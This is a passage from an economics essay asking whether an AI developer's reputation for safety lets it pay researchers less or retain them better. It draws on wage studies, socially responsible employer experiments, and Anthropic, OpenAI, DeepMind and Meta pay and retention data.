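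Early research, many steps away from a product, will often fall below that line, so the company does better by paying scientists less and letting them choose their own research. Work close to a valuable product is far above it, so the model predicts that companies will take back control as their research becomes more valuable, even though they must then pay scientists more.

AI developers have become more restrictive about what they publish. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, training data and training methods, citing both competition and safety. *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind was holding back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategic, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One former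 researcher told the newspaper that the shift from public research towards products was not what they had signed up for.

*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (WIRED, 2025) cited four people who thought OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. It reported that this had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team.

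These cases suggest that some AI researchers care enough about publishing to leave over it, but they don't show how much pay researchers would give up to publish. AI researchers' pay has risen during the same period, but the growing commercial value of the work would explain both the higher pay and the secrecy, so the rise is not evidence that employers are compensating researchers for the secrecy.

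### From freedom to safety

The benefits of a careful AI developer go mostly to other people, and a researcher gets her share of them wherever she works. Suppose she would happily pay $50,000 a year for one leading developer to be careful. If that developer will be careful with or without her, she can take a better-paid job at its rival and still get what she wanted. Publishing doesn't have this free-rider problem, because a biologist who publishes gets the credit for her discovery.

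A researcher might still accept less pay at a careful company for two reasons. First, her work might make the developer safer or help a careful company stay ahead of careless ones. This motive is plausible for a senior safety researcher but weaker for an engineer among thousands. Second, she may not want to take part in something she thinks is reckless, whatever difference her own work makes. This motive can support a wage discount because she can only satisfy it by choosing her employer. Experiments with socially responsible employers can help measure how much pay people would give up for this second reason, but Stern's data on biologists cannot.

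One result in this literature suggests that scientists might also accept lower pay for safety. Sauermann and Roach found that scientists who cared more about contributing to society wanted more pay to give up publishing, so they valued it at least partly as a way to do good. But this may not apply to a company's caution, which is usually not a scientist's own contribution in the way that a paper with her name on it is.

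The link with ability may not carry over to safety either. Stern assumed that better scientists value open science more because they win most of the recognition, but a brilliant researcher gets no more recognition than a mediocre one for working at a careful developer. Brilliant researchers might care more about safety because their work can do more harm, but that is a guess. Without some link between ability and concern for safety, a careful developer has no particular advantage in attracting the best people.

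Safety-minded staff may be more loyal than scientists who want to publish. Papers help a researcher get her next job, and Sauermann and Roach note that scientists who accept lower pay for that reason may later demand higher wages or leave. She can't take an employer's caution to her next job, so any pay discount for safety is likely to be smaller than the discount for publishing, but a larger share of it should last.

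Safety precautions can also restrict researchers' freedom. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up that progress. A careful developer also has reason to keep dangerous findings, model weights and security arrangements from outsiders, and sometimes from most of its own staff.

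The median price from Sauermann and Roach gives a rough idea of what forbidding publication could cost a careful developer. Suppose a rival pays $1 million and allows publishing, and the developer forbids it. A researcher with the median price would want $1.18 million to move to the developer. If she also values safety at $100,000, the developer still has to pay her $1.08 million. Its reputation for safety has saved it $100,000, but it pays more than its rival, so anyone comparing the two salaries would conclude that she placed no value on safety.

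If the rival stops publishing for commercial reasons, it loses that advantage. Both companies are then equally secretive, and the careful one can pay her $100,000 less than the rival. OpenAI and Google have tightened their publication rules since 2023, which has probably helped Anthropic by making its own restrictions less of a drawback.

A developer can also be secretive about capabilities and open about safety research. A careful employer that does this may offer an alignment researcher the problem she wants to work on, the computing power to study it and permission to publish her findings. Stern's biologists seem to have accepted lower pay for something very similar, so his evidence applies almost directly to her. It does not apply to an engineer who makes training runs faster and may not publish that work. The same employer offers this engineer less freedom than a university or an open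 company would, so only a concern for safety itself could lead her to accept lower pay.

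## Evidence that workers accept lower pay for an employer's social mission

If employers can pay less by promising recruits that their work will do some good, an AI developer known for being careful may be able to pay less too. No one appears to have tested this directly by offering AI researchers real jobs at careful and careless developers and recording how much pay they gave up to work at the careful ones. The closest evidence comes from charities, environmentally friendly companies and online gig work.

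### Nonprofit pay

For *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students to choose between pairs of similar jobs with equal pay. Nearly nine in ten would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and the median student among them wanted about $15,000 more a year to switch to Camel. Frank also found that Cornell graduates working for businesses earned much more than those working for nonprofits, even after adjusting for their subjects and grades.

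Camel had not offered the students jobs, so they could ask for high pay without giving anything up. The graduates may have given up money, but Frank could not see which offers they had turned down. Some who worked at charities may never have had a better-paid offer, and others may have wanted shorter hours or less pressure.

Larger studies disagree about whether nonprofits pay less. Leete (2001), in *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential*, used the 1990 census to compare 4.1 million private-sector employees. Across the whole economy, nonprofit staff earned about the same as similar people at for-profit companies, or slightly more. She found significant gaps within particular occupations and industries, presumably in both directions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) found that nonprofit workers earned 5 to 13 per cent more than others between 1994 and 2022, but 4 to 7 per cent less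 after it adjusted for workers' characteristics. Because the adjustments reversed the result, it's hard to be confident that they are complete.

*Nonprofit Wages* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston, 2017) partly accounts for unmeasured differences between workers by following people who changed jobs. Men at nonprofits earned less than similar men elsewhere, while women did not. But neither men nor women took a substantial pay cut when they moved between nonprofits and other employers. This suggests that the men who work for nonprofits would have earned less elsewhere too, for reasons the usual adjustments miss. People may also move to a nonprofit only when they can avoid a large pay cut.

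All these comparisons use an employer's legal form as a stand-in for its mission. Some nonprofit hospitals are run much like for-profit ones, and an AI company that sells shares would count as an ordinary business no matter how seriously it took safety. The results are therefore weak evidence either way on whether workers accept lower pay for a mission.

### Environmentally friendly employers in Sweden

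Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, had much better data from Swedish government records, with about 17 million yearly observations of men in private-sector jobs from 2001 to 2017. The records include scores from military enlistment tests of reasoning and personality, so the researchers could compare men of similar ability in the same occupation, year and municipality. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 sectors for environmental sustainability and counted the top fifth as sustainable. For some large companies, they also had environmental ratings from MSCI, a commercial rating firm.

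| Comparison | Lower annual earnings at the sustainable employer |
|---|---|
| All men, between sectors | 8.4% |
| IT specialists, between sectors | 9.8% |
| Men who never moved between sustainable and other sectors | 9.7% |
| Men who did move | 5.0% |
| Best-rated company against others in its industry | 4.1% |
| Best-rated company, following the same men over time | 1.6% |

Shorter hours do not explain the pay gap, because full-time staff in sustainable sectors worked at least as long as others. Better career prospects do not seem to explain it either, because the gap was between 7 and 10 per cent at every age examined, from 30 to 55.

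The comparison between sectors has a more serious weakness. The sectors people rated most sustainable include social work, education, recreation and legal services, while the lowest-rated include oil, coal, plastics and car making. Heavy industry may pay well because it uses expensive equipment, has strong unions or makes large profits to share, and an accountant at an oil company would benefit from all of that even if nobody cared about the environment.

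AI developers compete with others in their own industry, so the last two rows of the table are the best guide to what a careful developer could save, though they are also the least certain. The ratings cover mainly large listed companies, of which Sweden has few, and in the 2023 version of the study the best-rated company in an industry typically had only one or two rated competitors. When Krueger and colleagues used the full range of environmental scores instead of picking out the best company, the difference between companies was no longer statistically significant.

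Staff earned 1.5 per cent more than usual in years when their company attracted new bad publicity about its environmental, social or governance record. This is consistent with staff wanting more pay to work somewhere with a worse reputation, although the company may also have paid bonuses for extra work during the crisis.

The results for skilled workers differ between versions of the paper. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2023) reported that the gap was 1.6 percentage points larger for men whose reasoning scores were in roughly the top tenth, and 1.0 point larger for those with the best personality scores. These estimates compared people at the same company in the same year, so differences in company profits could not explain them. The 2026 abstract omits the claim about skill, and in the new version the gap shrinks as pay rises, from 16.3 per cent at the 5th percentile of wages to 3.3 per cent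 at the 95th.

Both findings could be true, because many able people have ordinary salaries. The fall from 16.3 to 3.3 per cent may also exaggerate how much pay matters. The study measured annual earnings, so the men at the bottom probably include many who worked only part of the year, and such men may be more common in education or recreation than in manufacturing. Because the calculation adjusts for occupation and schooling, men at the 95th percentile earn a lot for their occupation and schooling but may not be among the highest earners in Sweden.

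### Experiments with real and realistic jobs

Experiments can rule out differences between workers as an explanation for lower pay by randomly choosing who hears about an employer's good works. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, advertised short jobs on two online marketplaces, told a randomly chosen group of applicants about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded the pay each applicant would accept.

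*Can Companies Pay Less by Doing Good* describes two experiments in which some workers were told about an employer's social responsibility before saying what pay they wanted. The first used a fictitious company on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The message reduced pay demands only slightly on average, but the best performers reacted more strongly and gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have wanted for their better work. The second used a real start-up on Elance, a site for freelancers, where applicants who received the message bid 44 per cent less for the same job than those who did not.

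There are good reasons not to expect AI researchers to accept a 44 per cent discount. Giving up nearly half the pay for one short job is a small, one-time sacrifice, but a researcher would be giving up nearly half a salary every year. Burbano also told Columbia Business School that even purely self-interested people preferred responsible employers, because they expected a company that treated the community well to treat them well too. That reassurance is useful to a freelancer who has to trust a stranger online to pay. An AI researcher needs it less, having a contract and probably a friend who already works at the company.

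*Job Ads as Signals* (2026) shows how much workers can infer about a job from an advertised perk. In an experiment, German workers were offered hypothetical jobs with a monthly public transport pass, whose price anyone could look up. Many of them, including people who use public transport, valued the pass at more than twice its price. Advertising a perk also changed workers' beliefs about parts of the job that the advertisement didn't mention. If a reputation for safety makes people assume that a developer is well run, some of the wage discount they accept will be for good management, and it will shrink once they learn what the place is like.

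For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up their own data-entry business in the United States and varied both the wage and whether they described the work as socially beneficial. The description attracted 25 per cent more applicants, about as many as a 36 per cent raise would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes. The comparison with a raise doesn't show that the business could have cut wages by a similar amount and kept its staff, because applying for a job takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to taking it.

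The strongest study of job seekers' preferences is *Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024). The study, run with the large Brazilian job site Catho, asked 1,206 job seekers to rate 20 invented job postings each from 1 to 7. It randomised the wage, the benefits and any statement about the employer's environmental, social or governance practices. The job seekers knew the postings were invented, but Catho used their ratings to choose real openings to send them, so someone who exaggerated her concern for the environment would get worse suggestions.

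A statement of responsible practices, or a certificate from an outside body, raised a job's average rating by 0.098 points. Each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the wage raised it by 1.117 points. The ratio of these effects is 0.088, so responsible practices added as much to a job's appeal as a raise of about 9 per cent. The team's own calculation in cash terms gives 426 reais a month, or 10 per cent of the average wage in the sample.

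Preferences varied widely around that average. Skilled workers valued responsible practices about as much as a 16 per cent raise, and unskilled workers about as much as a 1.4 per cent raise. People without degrees, non-white people and political conservatives showed no clear preference for responsible employers. A follow-up paper, *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2025), found that job seekers disagreed more about these practices than about any other perk tested.

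Almost all AI researchers are highly educated, so they may resemble the Brazilians who cared about an employer's social mission. But if a developer's caution seems partisan, it might strongly attract some researchers and have no effect on the rest, which would bring back the problem of the marginal hire.

Companies' statements about the environment raised interest in a job, but statements about diversity, staff development, bribery or whistleblowing had no statistically significant effect. An outside certificate raised interest almost twice as much as a company's own description. AI safety is more like environmental protection than anti-bribery rules because outsiders bear most of the harm if a company is careless, but there is no equally familiar certificate for it.

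The Brazilian team also modelled the whole labour market. When productive companies in the model adopt responsible practices, skilled workers move to them, and skilled workers' pay rises by up to 4 per cent relative to everyone else's. Lower salaries are therefore not the only benefit to look for, since an AI developer might likewise use its appeal to hire more good people at the going rate.

Together these results suggest that better workers care more about an employer's conduct, a question that the research on scientists left open. Burbano's best performers, the Swedes with high test scores and the educated Brazilians all seemed to care more, and the socially beneficial job attracted the more productive data-entry workers. Each result is weak evidence. Doing small online tasks accurately is very different from designing a training run, and the Swedish result no longer appears in the latest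 abstract. But the results agree with each other, and a careful developer would gain a lot if AI researchers followed the same pattern.

### When good works backfire

A mission can also make staff behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 workers and found that 20 per cent more of them shirked their main task when the employer announced that it was doing good. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to do something a little bad. The good deed was a donation to UNICEF, according to Chicago Booth, and it had no significant effect on the quality of the work.

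The evidence is mixed. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found that full-time American workers were less willing to lie to an employer that did good, apparently because they would have felt worse about it. But that study measured what people said they would do, while List and Momeni observed what people did. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) reports an experiment in which a message about an employer's donations made gig workers more willing to take on extra work. The people who cared most about helping others responded most, as Besley and Ghatak's model of motivated workers would predict.

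List worked on both the experiment in which a mission attracted better workers and the one in which it increased shirking. The results are compatible, because a mission can attract better applicants and still lead them to shirk. Shirking is also easier on a dull task for a distant employer than in a research team. The danger at an AI developer is probably subtler, in that a researcher who thinks of her employer as the responsible one may feel less need to question a risky experiment. That would make safety harder to achieve even if she had accepted lower pay.

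### Pay of a million dollars a year

The median job seeker in the Brazilian experiment earned 2,750 reais a month, and the gig workers were bidding for short online jobs. Whether we can learn anything from their choices about people who earn a million dollars a year depends on how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

Economists usually write the value of pay w as u(w). If working for a careful company is worth an extra amount a to a researcher, she will accept w there instead of W elsewhere as long as u(w) + a is at least u(W). Suppose she would give up $10,000 of a $100,000 salary to work for a careful employer. The table shows what she would do if the going rate for her work rose to $1 million, under three assumptions about how much she would then value an extra dollar.

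| Value of an extra dollar at $1 million, compared with $100,000 | Pay she would give up out of $1 million | Rival offer that would tempt her from a $1 million job at the careful company |
|---|---|---|
| The same, u(w) = w | $10,000 | Over $1.01 million |
| A tenth, u(w) = ln w | $100,000 | Over $1.11 million |
| A hundredth, u(w) = −1/w | $526,000 | No offer would be enough |

The same modest preference at $100,000 could therefore have almost no effect at $1 million, or it could produce complete loyalty. Colonnelli and colleagues assumed the middle row when they built their model, so we can't use the model to determine which row is right.

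The Swedish data suggest that richer people give up a smaller share of their pay. The wage gap shrank from the bottom of the wage distribution to the top. It was also smaller for wealthier men than for the poorest fifth by wealth, for whom it was 9.3 per cent, although this difference by wealth disappeared when the economists followed the same men over time. A smaller share of a higher salary can still be more money. At the 3.3 per cent found near the top of the wage distribution, someone with a going rate of $1 million would give up $33,000 a year.

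The last row of the table is also doubtful for the researchers who care most. Rich people value extra money less once they run out of things they want to buy, but someone who worries about AI can always find a use for more. She could take an extra $500,000 from a careless developer and give it to safety research. If she thinks the donation would do more good than working at the careful company, she has no reason to accept lower pay there. But if a researcher refuses to help build something reckless, a donation can't make up for helping, so she is more likely to stay willing to accept less as her pay rises.

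Surveys of people who expect to earn well find larger pay sacrifices. Montgomery and Ramus asked students on business master's programmes, who expected to earn $103,650 on average, about a company that behaved ethically and cared for its employees, its community and the environment. Stacy Blackman Consulting's *The Lure of Corporate Responsibility* reports that 97.3 per cent said they would give up some pay to work there, and that the average sacrifice was $14,902, or 14.4 per cent. Part of that sacrifice would have been for better treatment of themselves, since the company also cared for its employees.

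In one real test of Montgomery's survey method, in 1978, he and a colleague interviewed business students and used their answers to predict which type of job each would take. They were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with less than 30 per cent for guessing, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008). But the method could predict most people's jobs from their views on pay and type of work and still exaggerate how much they would give up for ethics.

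Workers seem to give up less pay for a responsible employer than they say they would, though the size of the difference is uncertain. *Workers will accept lower pay at environmentally sustainable firms* (Clark, 2023) reports that nearly half of workers in a 2021 IBM survey of nine countries said they would accept a lower salary at a responsible organisation. In an online survey that Krueger and colleagues ran for the 2023 version of their study, people offered to give up about 10 per cent of their pay on average for a sustainable employer, and those willing to give up anything offered almost 20 per cent. The actual gap in the Swedish wage data was 5 to 10 per cent between sectors and 1.6 to 4.1 per cent between a top-rated company and its competitors. The comparison is rough because the survey covered different people from the wage data, but it suggests that, within an industry, people give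 up less than half of what they say they would.

Computer science students seem to give up little for ethics when they look for work. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. They asked respondents where they had applied and what would trouble them about an employer, such as military contracts or invasions of privacy, and then to explain any conflict between their answers. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Many justified applying to companies they disapproved of by saying that they needed the money or that unethical employers were impossible to avoid.

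One respondent would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Nobody choosing between two frontier developers risks homelessness, so the students may be a poor guide to people who could live comfortably on either salary. Their other excuse may be more relevant. If researchers think every developer is reckless, they have no reason to accept lower pay from any of them. A company that convinced them it was different would remove that excuse.

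None of these studies tested what happens when a rival offers several times someone's current pay. A researcher who earns $1 million at a careful developer, and would give up 14.4 per cent of her pay to work there, as the business students said they would, should leave for anything above $1.17 million. Even if she would work for 44 per cent less, like the freelancers on Elance, she would leave for anything above $1.79 million. To turn down double her pay, she would have to give up half of what the rival was offering, which is more than the average sacrifice in any of these studies. The evidence makes it plausible that a reputation for safety protects a developer against ordinary competing offers, but it gives much less reason to think that the reputation alone would keep the typical researcher when a rival offers to double her pay.

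## Pay, hiring and departures at the leading AI developers

Anthropic probably has the strongest reputation for safety of any frontier developer. If that reputation helps it hire and keep researchers, it should pay them less than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do, or lose fewer of them.

### What Anthropic spends on staff

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November 2026, about two weeks before its shares began trading. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reported that employees cost the company $106,920 per person per month in the third quarter, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Other reports on the filing said that Anthropic had about 5,300 staff and that equity pay made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion employee bill. At that rate, the average employee costs about $830,000 a year in shares and $450,000 in salary, bonuses, benefits and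 payroll taxes.

Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, about a seventh of its $33.24 billion revenue. Based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for third-quarter revenue, that share fell from 19 per cent in the first half of the year to about 10 per cent in the third quarter.

These totals also imply that staff cost about $1.55 billion a quarter in the first half, only slightly less than in the third quarter. The company was growing fast, so the average cost per person was probably higher earlier in the year, perhaps because of large one-off share awards or because later recruits were more junior. A single quarter's figure is therefore an unreliable basis for comparing companies.

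Researchers presumably cost more than the average employee. The average also excludes any later rise in the share price, because companies generally record shares at their value on the day of the grant.

### How its pay compares

An employee who costs $1.3 million a year may still be cheap if a rival would have paid her $2 million. The accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's British subsidiaries provide the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. The figures below, which include salaries, pensions and shares, come from City AM's *Anthropic* and Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026).

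| British subsidiary | Year | Staff | Total staff cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | 43 | £24 million | £560,000 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 55 | £60.7 million | £1.1 million |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 110 | £258 million | £2.3 million |

In 2024 Anthropic spent 49 per cent less per person than OpenAI did in the same country. If the whole gap came from staff accepting lower pay because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, they would be giving up more than the 44 per cent that freelancers on Elance gave up for a single short job. There are several reasons to think that most of the gap has other causes.

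Both subsidiaries were growing quickly, Anthropic's from six people and OpenAI's from 19. If the staff numbers are for the end of the year, they include people who had drawn only a few months' pay, which would make the cost per person look lower than it was, especially at Anthropic. In that case, if both hired at a steady pace through the year, Anthropic's subsidiary would have averaged about 25 people, at a cost of £980,000 each, and OpenAI's 37, at £1.64 million each. The gap would shrink from 49 to 40 per cent.

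With so few staff, a few very highly paid people can also shift the average. Five researchers on £5 million each would account for two-fifths of what OpenAI spent on its British staff in 2024. The two offices may have employed different kinds of people too. OpenAI's subsidiary does both commercial work and research, and the accounts don't provide a way to compare its researchers with similar ones at Anthropic.

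Shares are the biggest difficulty in comparing pay. They made up 40 per cent of Anthropic's British staff costs in 2024, recorded at their value at the time. A recruit who expected them to rise faster than OpenAI's could have accepted a package that looked much smaller without thinking she was giving anything up.

OpenAI's cost per British employee then doubled to £2.3 million (about $3 million) in 2025. Anthropic's worldwide average in the third quarter of 2026 was less than half that. This comparison is weaker than the first because it sets one London office against a whole company in a different year, but OpenAI's figure is again higher.

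On salary alone, Anthropic seems to pay much more than most employers of AI engineers and somewhat less than OpenAI, its closest rival. City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k* reported that Anthropic was advertising for research engineers in London at up to £630,000 before share options. The average salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025 was about £794,000, though that figure may include bonuses that a job advertisement would leave out. Founders, recruiters and investors told Sifted that European start-ups might pay £90,000 to £200,000 for similar roles.

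Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to compare because Google and Meta employ huge numbers of people who don't work on frontier AI. The evidence about them concerns individual deals. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind has held some researchers to agreements not to join a rival for six to twelve months after leaving, while paying them their normal salaries to do nothing. It also reports that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. Meta has offered researchers ten times that amount.

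Anthropic may pay its researchers less than OpenAI does, possibly much less. But the figures would look much the same if no one at Anthropic cared about safety and everyone there expected its shares to do well.

### Who stays and who leaves

The evidence on loyalty is better. Two firms have compared how well AI developers keep their staff, and both put Anthropic first.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, compared employee retention at AI developers in its 2025 *State of Talent Report*. The firm tracks people's careers through public profiles and similar records, and uses the data to find companies to invest in and to help them recruit. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from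 OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way.

The other firm is Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about where skilled people work. It gave its analysis to Fortune, which published it as Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. It counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and other technical staff, but not managers, executives, interns or people who deal with customers. It then divided each company's arrivals by its departures.

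In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these jobs for every one it lost, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio was about two in the third quarter of 2026, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023.

Both firms rely on what people disclose about themselves, so they still count people who have left without updating their profiles and miss researchers who have no public profile. Nolan notes that Zeki may undercount the people in these roles. Both firms also benefit from the publicity that surprising findings about talent attract. These problems are unlikely to turn a ratio of six into one of 22, but SignalFire's two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind could easily be noise.

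The ratios of moves between pairs of companies may partly reflect the companies' sizes. Suppose one developer has 4,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and 1 per cent of each company's engineers move to the other in a year. Forty people join the smaller company and ten join the larger, a ratio of four to one, although engineers at both are equally likely to switch. If SignalFire compared numbers of people rather than rates, some of Anthropic's advantage over its larger rivals would come from its smaller size.

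DeepMind's noncompete agreements also make its retention rate overstate how much its staff want to stay. A researcher who would otherwise move to Anthropic might stay to avoid spending a year away from a field that changes every month.

### How growth flatters the figures

A company that is growing quickly hires many people for each one it loses, even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. Suppose a company starts the year with N people, grows by a fraction g, and loses people equal to a fraction d of its starting workforce. It has to hire gN people to grow and dN to replace those who left, so its ratio of arrivals to departures is

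r = (g + d)/d = 1 + g/d.

Rearranging gives d = g/(r − 1), an estimate of departures that accounts for growth. Zeki found that since 2022 the number of researchers and engineers had grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at DeepMind.

| Developer | Kept, according to SignalFire | Arrivals per departure, according to Zeki | Yearly growth since 2022 | Implied yearly departures, as a share of starting staff |
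|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given | Not known |

If Anthropic had lost people at OpenAI's rate, its faster growth would still have given it a ratio of about eight. The difference between eight and 22 comes from fewer people leaving. On these estimates, Anthropic loses people at about a third of OpenAI's rate.

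The estimates are rough because they combine ratios for one period with average growth over several years. Anthropic's growth figure is probably about right, since its whole workforce also grew by roughly 150 per cent a year, from about 950 in November 2024, according to Contrary Research, to 5,300 less than two years later. The estimate for DeepMind is the least reliable. If DeepMind's growth had slowed to 10 per cent by 2026, the same ratio of two would mean that only 10 per cent of its staff were leaving each year, not much more than at Anthropic.

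Fast growth also means that most staff are new. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This is consistent with its growth, because a workforce that grows by 152 per cent a year doubles in nine months. People who have just joined may be waiting for their first shares, or may not have had time to become disappointed, so a low departure rate among them is weaker evidence of loyalty than the same rate among people who have been there for five years.

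Anthropic's staff are newer than DeepMind's, whose workforce takes almost three years to double, and this is a good reason to doubt a comparison of their departure rates. The comparison with OpenAI is much less doubtful because OpenAI's workforce has been doubling in about a year, so its staff are nearly as new as Anthropic's. Short tenure can't explain why OpenAI's staff leave at three times the rate of Anthropic's.

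The timing of hiring might have affected SignalFire's retention figures, depending on what the firm measured. If it counted everyone hired in the previous two years, including people who had joined the month before, a company that had done most of its hiring recently would have a higher retention rate. For example, if 20 per cent of recruits leave each year, a company that hires evenly over the two years still employs 81 per cent of them at the end, while one that does three-quarters of its hiring in the second year still employs 85 per cent. That four-point difference is larger than Anthropic's lead over DeepMind but much smaller than its lead over OpenAI.

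If SignalFire instead measured the share of recruits who stayed for two full years, growth would not distort the result, and Anthropic would have lost about 11 per cent of its recruits a year and OpenAI about 18 per cent. Those rates are fairly close to the estimates from Zeki's data, which is some reassurance that the gap between the two companies is real.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In June 2025 reports emerged that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast that Meta had caught "a lot fewer people from Anthropic", though it had tried to get more. He said some employees would not even talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) gives his account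 of how the company responded.

Anthropic did not match the offers. Amodei said the company assigns each recruit to a level and does not negotiate over it, because it considers negotiation unfair. He did not think someone should earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg happened to pick her. He called the episode "a unifying moment for the company".

Anthropic pays everyone at the same level the same, so its most committed researchers earn more than it would take to keep them, which makes them hard to poach. It also makes matching outside offers extremely expensive. If 30 people shared a level and one of them had an offer of $100 million, matching it for everyone would have cost $3 billion. Amodei may well have refused to match such offers on principle, but an employer who cared only about money would probably have refused too.

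His account is the main evidence that Anthropic's staff were unusually resistant to Meta's offers, and he had a strong interest in giving it. He did not say how many people received offers or how many accepted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly claimed that "none of our best people" had gone. If OpenAI's researchers also turned Meta down, a company could keep researchers without Anthropic's reputation for safety.

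Burleigh cited SignalFire's retention rates alongside the story of the refusals, but SignalFire had published them before news of the offers broke, so they don't show how staff responded. Zeki's ratios for 2025 are more useful because they cover the months when Meta was bidding. Anthropic still hired 22 people for each one it lost that year, so Meta cannot have taken many of its researchers.

A refusal may also be temporary. Andrew Tulloch, the researcher to whom Meta reportedly offered $1.5 billion, turned the offer down that summer but joined the company in October. Meta has also had trouble keeping people. Axios reported that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI, and Kabir mentions one with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion who left after a year. Amodei had predicted something like this, arguing that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot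 be bought", meaning commitment to a mission. The moves to OpenAI are evidence that money does not buy loyalty, but they don't show that a reputation for safety makes researchers more loyal.

OpenAI was more willing in some cases to pay to keep staff. It reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional shares worth $20 million or more, to stop people joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had left to create. Such payments should reduce departures, so Anthropic's lower departure rate is more impressive if, as Amodei says, the company does not respond to individual offers.

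### Other reasons to stay

Expected gains on shares are the most serious rival explanation. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion when Meta was making its offers, and at more than $183 billion in September 2025. In November 2026 Kabir wrote of a possible listing at $1.5 trillion. An employee who held about $4 million of shares in the summer of 2025 would have had $100 million at that valuation, ignoring any new shares issued since. Nobody could have been sure of this in advance, but an employee who cared about money could still have had reason to turn down Meta.

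How much each company's shares could grow also predicts Zeki's ranking fairly well. Anthropic was the smallest of the four companies and had the most room to grow. OpenAI was already worth several times as much, while DeepMind and Meta pay their staff in the shares of giant listed companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the most promising shares, also had the highest ratios. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly for shares in companies that had not yet listed.

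The theory fits SignalFire's figures less well, in which DeepMind retained staff at a far higher rate than OpenAI. Either DeepMind's restrictions on leaving were very effective, or its staff valued something there that OpenAI did not offer. A better test will come when Anthropic's staff can sell their shares, which now trade publicly. On the day trading began, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether they would leave. All the retention figures predate the listing.

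Computing power is a less convincing explanation. Google has enormous amounts of it, yet DeepMind, which used to gain twelve people for each one it lost, now gains two. Computing power may help explain why researchers leave small start-ups, but it can't explain why they prefer Anthropic to Google.

Momentum is a more plausible explanation, because people like to work for the company that is winning. By mid-2025 Anthropic's models had become popular with software developers, and the company was describing its latest as the best in the world at coding. DeepMind staff's reasons for leaving included frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, but they did not mention safety. One former engineer complained that people had joined a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

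Between 2023 and 2026, DeepMind restricted publishing, concentrated on its commercial models and fell behind its competitors, and its hiring advantage collapsed. No one has reported that it became much less careful over that period. If a company can lose most of its appeal to researchers without any change in its reputation for safety, another can presumably gain a lot of appeal the same way, so Anthropic's success in hiring may not be due to its reputation for safety.

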